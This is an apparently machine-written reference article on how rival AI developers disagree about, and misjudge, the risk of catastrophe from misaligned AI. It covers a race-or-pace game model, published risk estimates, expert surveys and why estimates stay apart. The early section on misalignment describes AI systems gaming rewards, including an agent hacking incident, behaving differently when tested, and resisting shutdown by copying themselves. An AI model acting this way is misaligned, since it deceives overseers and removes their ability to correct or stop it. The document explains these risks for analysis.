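# Disagreement and Misjudgement about Catastrophe Risk among Competing AI Developers

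## What does it mean for racing developers to disagree about catastrophe risk?

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build artificial intelligence that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many researchers fear that such an AI could escape its makers' control and cause global damage. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the competitors disagree about it. Here, a developer is a company or state that builds the most advanced AI, treated as a single decision maker. A developer that thinks the danger is remote has little reason to slow down, while one that thinks it is serious has good reason to hold back, unless it expects a less worried rival to push ahead anyway.

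### Misalignment, and why a catastrophe would spare nobody

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers meant to give it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways it can arise. Developers train AI partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system earns a numerical reward for doing what its trainers want. The reward only approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that systems already break rules to earn reward.

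A harder problem is that training shapes what a system does without revealing why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and the difference may show only in conditions that training never covered. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

An AI far more capable than people, usually called a superintelligence, could harm them without being hostile, for instance by consuming resources they need. Its makers could not count on switching it off. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a superintelligence would have an incentive to prevent a shutdown, perhaps by spreading copies of itself across the internet.

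How likely all this is remains an open question. Some writers expect that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at sound moral values and act on them, though philosophers dispute both claims. Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review of the evidence quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Careful people can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk.

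"Catastrophe" below always means a disaster that follows from loss of control over misaligned AI and harms every developer, including those that lost the race. A developer that refrains from releasing a dangerous AI is therefore still fully exposed to the mistakes of a rival that does release one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive as long as its enemy refrains too. In some other models of AI competition, the risk isn't shared. *To regulate or not* (2019), which studies when a race produces unsafe development, puts the risk only on the player who skips precautions, so the worst a reckless player can do to a cautious one is win the race.

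### What a race model is

A game-theoretic race model is a simplified mathematical description of a competition. It specifies the players, the choices each can make, and each player's payoff for every outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is for that player. Solving the model means finding an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

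Much later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report later published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with safety 0.7 causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

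In a simple example of this pressure, two teams regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows even its own. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount. A win avoids disaster with probability equal to the team's safety level, so that is how much winning is worth to it. But the reduction also adds the same small amount of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If each team knows its own capability, the formulas derived by Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster probability of two thirds, whether or not it also knows its rival's.

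In this model, every team knows exactly how a safety level translates into a probability of disaster, and teams can lack information only about capability. In most later models, all players also know the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adopts the Armstrong model's assumptions, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives both rival states the same 15% risk, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the hazard "a known function" of how far the firms have advanced.

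Assuming that all players see the same danger keeps the mathematics manageable and helps show that competition can make players reckless even when they understand the danger. But the assumption excludes races in which players see different dangers. Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among the extensions they leave to future work, and conjecture that these would affect when a pause is rational.

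### What developers can disagree about

Developers may disagree about the size of the risk. A developer's perceived risk is the probability of catastrophe it assigns to racing, which means developing at full speed and accepting the danger. The actual risk may be higher or lower. The optimist is the rival with the lower perceived risk and the pessimist is the one with the higher, regardless of who is right. Rendall and colleagues think such disagreement is likely even among developers who are all trying to act responsibly. Researchers disagree too. In survey data that Roussel and colleagues cite, 38% to 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

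Developers may also disagree about whose AI would be safer. Tan starts with a race between two equal players, then lets each believe that its own safety work is better than its rival's, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Besides wanting the prize, it then wants to win because it thinks a win by its rival would be more dangerous. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities. The premium grows with that loss, so the developer that most dreads a catastrophe may be the most eager to lead. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Those statements also serve to justify what their companies were doing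 anyway, so they are weak evidence of the companies' motives.

Finally, a developer may misperceive its rival's beliefs. Two developers might both put the risk at 15% while each thinks the other puts it at 2%, so each expects the other to ignore a danger they both recognise. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a closely related problem, in which each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium of their model ends in disaster, although both firms would prefer to stop together. The firms in the model are unsure of their rival's rationality rather than its estimate of the risk, but the practical difficulty is similar, since each has to guess whether the other would match its restraint.

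### A game with two developers

The following game is this reference's own. It is an illustration, and its numbers are round figures, not estimates.

Two equally capable developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to pace, which means holding back enough to avoid the danger. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both get −4. A developer that races against one that paces wins with probability 0.8. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. A catastrophe happens with probability p if the winner raced and never if the winner paced, whatever the loser did.

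The game makes sense only if a catastrophe is worse than a defeat, and not every model assumes this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival state and a catastrophe as equally bad in its race model, but acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. The figure of 0.8 for the racer's advantage is close to the roughly 0.82 that Roussel and colleagues' formulas give for equally capable states at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot.

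Suppose that the rival paces. A developer that also paces has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A developer that races wins with probability 0.8, and a win is now worth 1 with probability 1 − p and −4 with probability p, or 1 − 5p on average. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 − 5p), which is 0.8 − 4p. This exceeds 0.5 as long as p is below 7.5%. Writing w for the racer's chance of beating a pacer and D for the cost of catastrophe, the general formula is

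(w − 1/2) / (w(1 + D)) = 0.3 / 4 = 7.5%.

This is the lower threshold, the perceived risk below which a developer races even if its rival paces.

Now suppose that the rival races. If the developer races too, the winner is certain to be a racer, so a catastrophe happens with probability p, and otherwise each has an even chance of the prize. That is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) − 4p, or 0.5 − 4.5p. If the developer paces, it wins safely with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 the rival wins and brings the risk p with it, which is worth 0.2 − 3.2p. Pacing is the better choice once p passes 23.1%, and in general once it passes

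(w − 1/2) / (1/2 + D(1 − w)) = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23.1%.

This is the upper threshold, the perceived risk above which a developer paces even if its rival races.

Three developers with different beliefs would see the same game as follows. Each figure is the payoff the developer expects, given its own perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Race, rival paces | Pace, rival paces | Race, rival races | Pace, rival races | Best choice |
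|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.14 | Always race |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.28 | Copy the rival |
| 40% | −0.80 | 0.50 | −1.30 | −1.08 | Always pace |

A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% races whatever its rival does. If both developers put it at 2%, both race and each expects a payoff of 0.41, although each would expect 0.50 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that puts the risk at 40% does best by pacing whatever its rival does, even though it then expects to lose four times in five against a rival that races.

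At 15%, a developer does best to pace only if its rival paces. This policy, called conditional restraint, is best for any developer between the two thresholds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also tentatively conclude from their own table of payoffs that the incentives favour racing only if the opponent races. The heads of two leading companies have described similar positions. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". They report that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Answers to a hypothetical question on a conference stage are easy to give and do not settle what either company would do.

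The two thresholds have counterparts in Roussel and colleagues' model, which has one switching point for a state whose rival pauses and another for one whose rival races. They hold the risk at 15% and ask how harmful a catastrophe must be before a state pauses. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low technological uncertainty, their formulas give switching points of about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. A harm of 4 times that value lies between them, so a state in their model would also copy its rival.

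The thresholds depend on how a developer values defeat relative to catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who raise the possibility that some officials might reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". For a developer that regards defeat as no better than catastrophe, D is 0, and the thresholds rise to 37.5% and 60%. If D is 9, they fall to 3.8% and 13%. Two developers can therefore both perceive a 15% risk and still choose differently because one of them minds losing more. Their disagreement is then about values, so evidence about the AI would not resolve it.

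The upper threshold also depends on the pacer's chance of winning. If a racer always beat a pacer, w would be 1 and the upper threshold would be 100%, however large D was. Against a racing rival, a developer would then face the same probability of catastrophe whether it raced or paced, so only the prize would affect its choice. Tan's main result rests on this reasoning. In his model, the expected harm from catastrophe is the same for leader and follower, and he concludes that no catastrophe, however large, would deter a race. In the game here, a pacer still beats a racer one time in five, which gives a pessimist a reason to pace even when its rival races.

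So far a developer has assigned the same risk to both AIs. Suppose instead that it puts the risk of its rival's racing at 40% and the risk of its own at 20%, because it trusts its own engineers more. If the rival races, the developer now expects −0.80 from racing and −1.08 from pacing, so it races. If it thought its own AI was as dangerous as the rival's, it would pace. Confidence in its own AI is therefore enough to turn unconditional restraint into conditional restraint, even though its estimate of the rival's risk hasn't changed.

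Every payoff in the table is an expectation based on a belief that may be wrong. Suppose the actual risk is 15%. A developer that perceives 2% and races against a pacing rival expects 0.72, but its true expected payoff is 0.20, which is worse than the 0.50 it would have had by pacing. The rival's expected payoff falls from 0.50 to −0.28, though it misjudged nothing and took no risk. Misjudging the rival can also do harm, even when both developers judge the technology correctly. If each perceives 15% but believes the other perceives 2%, each expects the other to race and so races itself. Both end up with −0.18, when pacing together would have given them 0.50 each.

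## How far apart are developers' estimates of catastrophe?

In the two-developer game, each developer has an exact perceived risk, but real developers seldom publish one. The evidence consists of remarks by company heads, warnings from their staff, safety reports on particular models, and surveys of researchers, few of whom work at the leading companies. People in the industry call such an estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom, though "doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some speakers mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

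### What the heads of companies have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer had asked him for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Axios explained the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase was vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites another estimate, in which he put the chance of an outcome "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Both phrases could cover people misusing AI as well as people losing control of it.

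Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Scher and colleagues write that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has mostly described the risk without giving numbers. Scher and colleagues quote him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". More recently he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, has been more definite. In a statement that Axios quotes, he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". Expecting something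 normally means thinking it more likely than not, so this amounts to a risk of over 50% if alignment does not improve. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano also sees a "meaningful risk" of such a loss of control in the very near term. This is one board member's view, and Altman's may well differ.

Neither of Axios's two articles from September 2026 includes an estimate from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or the head of any Chinese laboratory. This does not show that they think the risk is small or have refused to estimate it. Hassabis has said he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which suggests that he takes the danger seriously but does not imply a particular probability. The most sceptical person Axios lists is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now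 the founder of AMI Labs. He says that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Amodei and Musk, the two heads who have given a figure, are therefore only about five percentage points apart. But both have spoken about the danger for years. A head who thought the danger negligible would have less reason to calculate a probability or announce one, so developers' views probably differ more than the published figures do.

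### What their staff have said

Company staff began to speak more openly in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

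Others have given higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading companies, including Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.

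These views can't be taken as typical within the companies, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Still, they make it harder to treat a developer as a single decision maker. An OpenAI researcher has reportedly given an estimate of 70%, while his chief executive has given none, and it is unclear whose belief should count as the company's.

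Coxon also thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic differ. In remarks quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well but "are locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, people at Anthropic perceive a higher risk than people at OpenAI do, and both companies race anyway. He has seen both companies from the inside, but he is only one witness and had just left in protest.

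### Judgements about particular models

Companies also assess the models they have already built. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the Risk Reports that Anthropic published in February and August 2026, along with system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests.

An assessment of this kind is narrower than p(doom). A company can consistently judge that its current model is very unlikely to cause a disaster through misalignment and believe that a much more capable successor might well do so. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. That is compatible with Amodei's 25%, and even with Irving's 50%. Perceived risk in the game refers to the AI at the end of the race, so a reassuring judgement about the current model doesn't measure it. Such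 judgements may matter more for the next step, since a developer that rates each new model as safe enough to release may never reach the point where its own rules require it to stop.

### What surveys of researchers have found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

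The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

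Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher.

This survey remains the best evidence on how widely informed people disagree, but it is weak evidence about developers. The survey's authors think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so the results would be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to respond than others.

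Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the difference from the AI Impacts result mainly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and answer format, and to more than two years of AI progress.

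Cybernews, a technology news site, ran a smaller and more recent survey from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% of the 103 researchers surveyed found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. These judgements of plausibility can't be converted into probabilities of catastrophe.

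*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in which they had relevant knowledge, the experts distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by September 2030.

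On average, the experts gave AI misalignment a 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions, and about a 17% chance without new precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. They also found that the experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement, since there is no record of past cases on which to base an estimate. The experts remained divided after three rounds of reading one another's arguments.

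Professional forecasters tend to give lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. In those tournaments, a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths rather than one million, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do.

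*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the median researcher's answer, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The table gives the main estimates along with the outcome, time span and condition attached to each.

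| Source of estimate | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom" | None | None |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None | None |
| Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None | None |
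| Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Median researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None |
| Delphi panel, misalignment | About 17% | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | 5 years | No new precautions |
| Delphi panel, misalignment | 9% | As above | 5 years | Practical precautions |

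The Delphi panel gave a 17% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, and Hubinger gave a 10% chance of extinction. People with identical beliefs could give both estimates, because the first outcome is much less severe. They could also give Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", because many such futures would not kill everyone.

The estimates also cover different time spans. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would mean a risk of about 1% a year, the Delphi panel's 9% over five years nearly 2%, and Williams's 70% over three years about 33%. The danger probably varies from year to year, though, because it depends on when someone builds a sufficiently capable system, and people disagree about that too.

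The time spans of these estimates also change as others repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to about 2036. The Los Angeles Times shortened this to "this decade" in the summary above its article, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated it as "by 2030".

Shendruk mainly objects that p(doom) figures have no data behind them and carry unearned authority. Some people who give such figures largely agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios observed that a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It is therefore unwise to treat a difference between 10% and 15% as a disagreement, though a difference between 1% and 50% surely is one.

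Speakers may also have reasons to distort their estimates. Critics called Hubinger's post fear marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from harms AI already causes, while executives grow rich. A high estimate can also support a call for regulation or help recruit researchers who want to work on the danger. Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

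But executives may also have reasons to sound calmer than they are. Coxon claims that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Ma (2026) reported in August that Amodei has had to answer the charge that he is responsible for the public's sense of doom. The marketing explanation also fits the surveys poorly, because thousands of researchers, most of them with no share sale to promote, gave anonymous answers in the same range as the company heads. Incentives could push an individual statement in either direction, and outsiders have no good way to correct for them.

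### The estimates and the two thresholds

In the game from the first section, a developer always races if its perceived risk is below 7.5%, copies its rival if that risk is between 7.5% and 23.1%, and always paces if it is higher. If the estimates in the December 2024 survey of researchers are not adjusted for outcome, time span or condition, a developer that agreed with the lower quartile (1%) would always race, one that agreed with the median (10%) would copy its rival, and one that agreed with the upper quartile (25%) would always pace.

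On the same rough reading, a developer with Musk's estimate of 20% would copy its rival, and one with Amodei's 25% would pace whatever its rival did, so both would end up pacing. But xAI and Anthropic both continue to build more capable models, so the reading must be wrong somewhere.

The payoffs are one possible reason. In the game, a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good. If it were 3.5 times as bad, the upper threshold would rise to 25%. Below 3.5, a developer with Amodei's estimate would race if its rival did.

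The estimates may also measure something other than perceived risk, and correcting for this could raise or lower them. If half of a 25% estimate reflected misuse by people, only 12.5% would concern misalignment, and the developer would copy its rival instead of always pacing. But an overall estimate already allows for the chance that nobody races to the end. If a developer puts the total risk at 12% and thinks there is an even chance that the industry will slow down enough to be safe, its perceived risk from racing is 24%, and it would always pace.

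The missing estimates could matter more than any of these corrections. If the head of a rival company privately puts the risk at 5%, that rival always races in the game. A developer that puts the risk at 20% would then race too, because it copies its rival, and only a developer that puts it at 25% would still hold back.

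## Why do estimates stay apart, and when do they herd together?

When a developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% meets one that puts it at 25%, each has a reason to think again, because the other may know something it doesn't. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people's estimates must be identical under certain conditions. The people must be rational and start from the same prior, which is the probability they assign before seeing the evidence. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on risky steps that any one of several actors could take alone, their current estimates and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

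### How honest estimates would converge

Suppose developers A and B both start with a 20% probability that the next AI is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. If A's test raises the alarm and B's does not, then by Bayes' rule A's estimate rises to 50% and B's falls to about 6%.

They then tell each other their estimates. B knows A's starting estimate and how the tests work, so it can infer from "50%" that A's test raised the alarm. Likewise, A can infer from "6%" that B's test stayed quiet. An alarm and a quiet test of equal strength cancel out, so both developers return to 20% without showing each other their data.

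### Which conditions fail

Developers can agree while keeping their evidence private, as the two in the example did. But each could infer the other's test result from its estimate only because it knew the other's prior. Suppose that A doesn't know B's prior. B's estimate of 6% could come from a prior of 20% and a quiet test, or from a prior of about 1.5% and a test that raised the alarm. If B's test was quiet, A should lower its estimate from 50% to 20%. If it raised the alarm, A should go up to 80%, because there have been two alarms.

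Developers have little reason to share a prior about AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to derive one from. The paper on the unilateralist's curse calls identical priors an especially doubtful assumption in practical disagreements. Even people with the same information can report different probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star would put it at 4/6.

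The theorem also requires honest estimates that everyone can recognise as honest. Companies that won't share their test data have similar reasons not to share a frank estimate. If A thinks B would announce 6% whatever its test had shown, A learns nothing from the announcement and should stay at 50%. A company that has staked its future on racing may also sincerely give too much weight to reassuring evidence, and outsiders would find this motivated reasoning hard to distinguish from a low prior.

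### What happened when people tried to agree

Forecasting experiments remove some of these obstacles, because the participants are not selling AI and can see one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, including specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

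Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for that kind of explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. Others saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives.

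The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI an incentive to avoid being shut down. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which doesn't match the paper's breakdown.) But worry could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

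Rosenberg and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. The sceptics read texts making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Members of the two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

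At the start, the median sceptic estimated a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median worried participant estimated 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were responding to AI more seriously than they had expected.

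By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so ignorance of those arguments can't be the main reason this group still disagreed. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with less settled views might have moved further. For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

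### Where the two sides part

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the danger by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

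The figure is so small partly because an estimate must already average over everything its holder might learn. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect to raise it much, and can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The two groups were also unsure about different things. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies appeared or AI systems actually sought power.

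The groups agreed more in some respects than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried participants at 40%. They disagreed far more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants reasoned from the many species that disappeared after a more intelligent one arrived. In Aumann's terms, these are different priors, and eight weeks of shared evidence and argument didn't remove the difference.

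Developers with different estimates may still behave the same way. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. In the two-developer game, though, a developer that perceives a 1% risk would copy its rival only if a catastrophe were more than 36.5 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 4 times, and would pace unconditionally only if it were more than 147.5 times as bad.

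Other factors may also keep the groups apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* observes that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which may reflect a difference in personality. It also mentions motivated reasoning as a possible cause, but the project didn't test either explanation.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis with a very different method. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models split each argument into its stated and unstated premises, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. For existential risk, they then paired every reassuring conclusion with every worried one from a different speaker. They judged that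 7,526 of these pairs contradicted each other, and looked for the premises behind each contradiction.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests argued mostly about how AI would develop and about cause and effect, and less about present facts or what is desirable. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

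Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave in public, which may differ from their private ones. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this supports the extraction more than the models' later judgements about where two arguments conflict. The podcast guests also weren't choosing whether to race, so we can learn little from the analysis about how much worse each of them thinks a catastrophe would be than losing to a rival.

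Forecasting records do not yet show whether optimists or pessimists are better judges of catastrophe. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

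### How developers could herd

Developers may also agree too easily. A developer can see what its rivals release but not their internal tests. If a rival releases a powerful AI, the rival's tests were presumably reassuring, and the developer might give that more weight than a warning from its own tests. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the early 1990s and call the result an information cascade.

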